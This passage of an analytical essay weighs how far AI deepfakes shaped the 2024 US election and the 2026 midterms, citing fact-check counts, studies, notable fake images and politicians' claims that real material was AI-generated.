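Comparing turnout would be more informative than either point. Kramer's list, judging by its file name, came from records of who had voted in the 2020 Democratic primary. With the equivalent records for 2024, a researcher could check whether the people he targeted voted less often than similar Democrats he left out. The FCC didn't need this comparison because caller ID law punishes the intent to defraud whether or not anyone is deceived. The federal court didn't need it either, since the Voting Rights Act also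 forbids unsuccessful attempts to intimidate or coerce voters.

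## How the feared wave of deepfakes compared with the campaign

The News Literacy Project, a media-education nonprofit, catalogued 941 falsehoods about the 2024 US election and found AI in only 6% of them, or about 56, according to its *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*. The most common tactic, with 147 entries, was to make a claim without evidence.

PolitiFact came to a similar view in its December 2024 review. Two of the biggest falsehoods of the autumn were the claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets and a set of invented stories about the government mishandling hurricane relief. Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI didn't drive the spread of either. Trump also claimed repeatedly that illegal immigrants were coming into the country to vote, which he could spread in speeches without AI.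 Polling found that more than half of Americans worried about noncitizens voting, though a poll can't show how much of that worry came from Trump.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, made the sceptics' argument most fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They examined all 78 cases of AI use that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024 and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. These included parodies, chatbot errors and speeches that candidates openly translated with AI. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used an AI clone of it to read his typed messages to voters.

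For the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what the same thing would have cost without AI, with a hired voice actor, video editor or Photoshop expert. It was never more than a few hundred dollars. (One video in WIRED's collection turned out to have used a hired actor anyway.)

Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation is that demand for falsehoods matters more than supply. People believe and share claims that fit their existing views, so a crude edit works about as well as a polished deepfake. People on the other side will reject the claim however realistic it looks. More fakes would then mostly compete for the attention of the same committed partisans. Kapoor and Narayanan think this applies best to close races in polarised countries where both parties already reach most voters, which describes the US in 2024 well.

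This argument applies less well to lies about how to vote. The New Hampshire robocall targeted Biden's own party and used a voice its members had reason to trust, so it didn't depend on partisan grievance. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an impressionist could have recorded the same message, and they doubt that many people would believe the president was phoning them.

### What the counts miss

The 6% is a share of the falsehoods catalogued, regardless of how many people saw each one, so a picture that hardly anyone noticed counts the same as one with millions of views. The catalogue also contains only what its compilers found and could recognise as AI, so a good voice clone shared in a private WhatsApp group would probably not appear in it.

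Kapoor and Narayanan concede that WIRED's list may have many gaps too, but note that a German Marshall Fund list covering a somewhat longer period had only 133 cases worldwide. They classify cases as deceptive or harmless by what the maker intended, so a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong information is counted among the 39 non-deceptive cases even though the voter is misinformed.

Meta reported an even lower figure than the News Literacy Project. It said AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. But the total seems to include misinformation on every subject, which would lower the percentage, and Meta had an interest in reporting a small number.

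These gaps could hide many fakes, but the gaps would have to be enormous to turn 6% into the "explosion of AI-generated disinformation" that O'Sullivan had expected. Many more headlines about AI fakes followed the robocall, as he predicted, but there was no explosion as far as anyone can tell from the counts. No second robocall became as prominent. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University political scientist who helps run a database of political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that he saw no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead people about polling places. The largest group of deepfakes in his database was satire.

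### Pictures rather than voices

O'Sullivan had reported that experts worried more about audio deepfakes than video, but most of the campaign's AI fakes were pictures. AI was involved in 45 of the first 672 falsehoods catalogued by the News Literacy Project, and most of that AI content consisted of wholly invented pictures of Trump, Biden or Harris, according to the project's *Track the trends*.

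Several of the pictures showed Trump among Black voters. Brown and Klepper (2024) had reported on similar images in March, in *Fake images of Donald Trump with Black supporters highlight worries*. Such images exaggerated a candidate's popularity, as did nearly a fifth of the falsehoods in the finished catalogue. AI made them easy to produce, but misleading crowd photographs and invented endorsements served the same purpose.

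On 18 August 2024 Trump posted several pictures on Truth Social suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. One showed Swift dressed as Uncle Sam, with a headline telling people to vote for Trump, according to DFRLab's *Fake it off* (2024). Others showed women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts. One of the posts he shared was labelled satire, and two of the pictures were real photographs of a Trump supporter who liked Swift. Hany Farid, the forensics expert from O'Sullivan's 2023 demonstration, called this mixture of real and fake "particularly devious", according to Fortune (2024).

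The post, which included the best-known AI images of the campaign, went badly if Trump hoped to gain Swift's fans. In September she endorsed Harris and said the fake images had moved her to speak up, though she might have endorsed Harris anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that anyone with Photoshop could have put the same words on an existing picture of her.

Fake voices continued to circulate after the New Hampshire robocall. In July Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared a parody advertisement in which a clone of Harris's voice ridiculed her candidacy. The video's maker had labelled it a parody, but Musk's post omitted the label. The script was absurd enough that most listeners probably recognized it as a parody anyway. The video is a reasonable example of what O'Sullivan feared about audio, but one prominent parody and one robocall don't make audio the campaign's main problem.

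There is also little evidence that AI made falsehoods more convincing or helped them spread. The 2020 Washington University experiments, still the most direct test though now dated, found that deepfake video deceived people no more than text did. Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College co-wrote a study of 2024 memes, which found that AI-generated images spread less than traditional memes.

### Who could make a fake, and who bothered

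O'Sullivan's claim that anybody could now make a convincing fake held up well. In March, his CNN colleague Clare Duffy reported on tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose head he had interviewed about the Republican advertisement. Its researchers asked four image generators for pictures such as Biden ill in a hospital bed or boxes of ballots in a dumpster. The companies' rules prohibited misleading images, but the generators produced realistic and potentially misleading ones in 41% of the tests (CNN, 2024). The tests support O'Sullivan's remark, made at SXSW the same month, that having a policy is different from acting on it.

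Two weeks before the election, another colleague, Hadas Gold, showed on CNN how she had used an Adobe program to add a car crash to a real photograph in less than a minute. She said experts worried that someone would post a similar picture and claim the crash had closed a polling station.

Russia mostly faked videos with actors rather than AI. Shortly before the vote, a video appeared in which a man claiming to be a Haitian immigrant said he would vote at least twice for Harris in Georgia. Georgia's secretary of state said everything in it was fake, including the ID cards. On 1 November, American intelligence agencies attributed it to "Russian influence actors" in a joint statement published by the office that oversees them (ODNI, 2024), which did not mention AI. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud* links the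 Georgia video to a network called Storm-1516, which also staged a video of someone destroying Trump ballots in Pennsylvania.

In *A pro-Trump influencer says a Russian agent paid him $100*, Isabel Rosales and Paul P. Murphy of CNN interviewed the man who first posted the Georgia video, on an X account with more than 650,000 followers. He said that Simeon Boikov, a registered Russian agent in Australia, had paid him $100 for the post and the same amount about ten other times. The article gives two view counts for the post before he deleted it, more than half a million and more than 2.6 million.

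Even the lower figure is far larger than the 9,581 calls in New Hampshire. AI could have replaced the actors, but Boikov would still have needed someone with an audience. This episode is the best American example supporting Kapoor and Narayanan's older argument that distribution is the hard part of an influence operation. The federal centre that monitors foreign influence had similarly judged in September that AI had not "revolutionized" such operations.

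O'Sullivan's prediction that fakes in state and local races would be harder to catch remains plausible, but these records are not enough to test it. The News Literacy Project tracked the presidential race, and Schiff limited his own conclusion to "at least the presidential election". Joshua Graham Lynn, who runs the anti-corruption group RepresentUs, told Gold that tricking enough people in one district of a swing state could "throw the whole election", but he was describing a risk.

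### Politicians who blamed AI

O'Sullivan's best prediction was that genuine recordings would be dismissed as deepfakes, and it had started to come true before he made it. In January 2024 he asked Wolf to imagine Trump calling a genuine tape a deepfake. In December 2023 Trump had already said that the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump Republicans, used AI in a montage of his gaffes. PolitiFact established that the clips were real.

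The most famous case came in August 2024, after Harris drew a large crowd to an airport near Detroit. Trump wrote that she had "A.I.'d" a photograph of the crowd and that nobody had been there. The Harris campaign replied that a staff member had taken the photograph and that it had not been altered with AI, according to ABC News' *Trump falsely claims a crowd photo from Harris' campaign rally in Detroit*. Farid ran the photograph through two computer models and found no sign of AI or manipulation. Michigan Public (2024) connected the episode to the liar's dividend, a term law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined in 2018.

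In September CNN's Andrew Kaczynski and Em Steck reported that Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, had made offensive comments on a pornography forum. Robinson blamed AI, but an expert told a local television station that what Robinson described would be "nearly impossible".

Both cases differ slightly from the one O'Sullivan had in mind, a politician dismissing an embarrassing tape as AI. Trump used the excuse for a picture of someone else's supporters, and Robinson used it for written posts. People who weren't politicians used it too. When some second cousins of Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, posed for a photograph in support of Trump, people online dismissed it as AI.

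O'Sullivan was right that politicians would use deepfakes as an excuse, but there is no good evidence yet that it helped them much. Robinson lost his election and Trump won his, but neither result isolates the effect of a denial. To measure that effect, a researcher would need to know how many people believed Trump about the crowd but would not have believed him if he had called the photograph old or doctored.

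O'Sullivan does not appear to have reported on the Swift images, the Harris crowd or the Georgia video, or to have reviewed his forecast after the vote. His colleague Amara Walker discussed the crowd claim in CNN's *AI, Disinformation, and the 2024 Election* (2024), and another colleague, Jake Tapper, used a deepfake of himself to warn viewers in CNN's *Can you tell the difference?* (2024). O'Sullivan had covered some campaign images earlier, including the 2023 Republican advertisement. The article on Slovakia that he wrote with Devine and others also mentioned AI-generated pictures of Trump on Jeffrey Epstein's plane with teenage girls.

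### Did the warnings help?

People who warned about deepfakes can reasonably reply that their warnings may have kept the harm small. Schiff told PolitiFact that he believed public attention, detection work and bans had all mattered. Sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections, many of them requiring disclaimers. Meta made political advertisers disclose their use of AI. OpenAI barred campaigns from using its services and blocked the creation of pictures of real people, and the FCC had imposed a large fine over the New Hampshire robocall.

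The most concrete evidence is that OpenAI and Meta said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. This shows the limits had some effect, but the companies did not say how many of those users wanted to deceive anyone, and users refused by ChatGPT could try another generator. By August, the alternatives included Grok, from Musk's company xAI, which let people post realistic pictures straight to X. PolitiFact also found that Meta's tool would readily make pictures to support the story about Haitians and pets.

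*Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that the influencers, political consultants and other creators it examined tended to keep their use of AI obvious, or to use it to promote someone, because they wanted to limit legal and reputational risks. If operatives think this way, laws and bad publicity can deter them. The study presents this as an alternative to explanations like Kapoor and Narayanan's, which stress cost and distribution. It does not show how many deceptive fakes Americans would have made without these deterrents.

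Public awareness probably helped in some cases. The R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* argues that months of warnings had made voters sceptical and reporters quick to respond, and cites how quickly people questioned the Swift pictures. (It says that Swift endorsed Harris "days later", but she did so about three weeks later.) The same scepticism may have made it easier to doubt that the Harris crowd was real.

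Luck also played a part. In a separate analysis, the R Street Institute notes that Trump's clear win and Harris's concession the next day removed the chance to spread deepfakes during a disputed count. So the election never really tested the feared scenario a US official had described to CNN, a deepfake of a secretary of state.

The feared deepfakes also failed to appear in 2020, when few of these laws and limits existed, and this is the strongest evidence against the defenders' argument. The comparison isn't decisive because the tools were much worse then, but it makes it hard to credit the precautions with most of the absence of deepfakes in 2024. More likely, they stopped a small number of fakes in a campaign where liars already had easier methods.

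### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used far more AI two years later. By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 advertisements with AI-generated material, worth more than $137 million, against $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to the Chinese state news agency in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Republican campaigns and their allies made more than 80% of them, often to show opponents beside divisive Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Most did not tell voters where the material came from, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). In April, The American Prospect (2026) noted that there were no federal rules on the practice and that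 most state laws on political deepfakes required only disclosure. Suspicious voters could get little help from chatbots, most of which failed to recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own, in tests that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August. Its researcher Abdiaziz Ahmed reported the results in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026). So the 2024 finding that AI was marginal no longer holds for political advertising. But the $137 million is only the value of advertisements containing AI, and doesn't show how many of them deceived anyone or what share of the year's falsehoods they made up. Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) reported less than two weeks before the vote that their effect on the election was still unknown.
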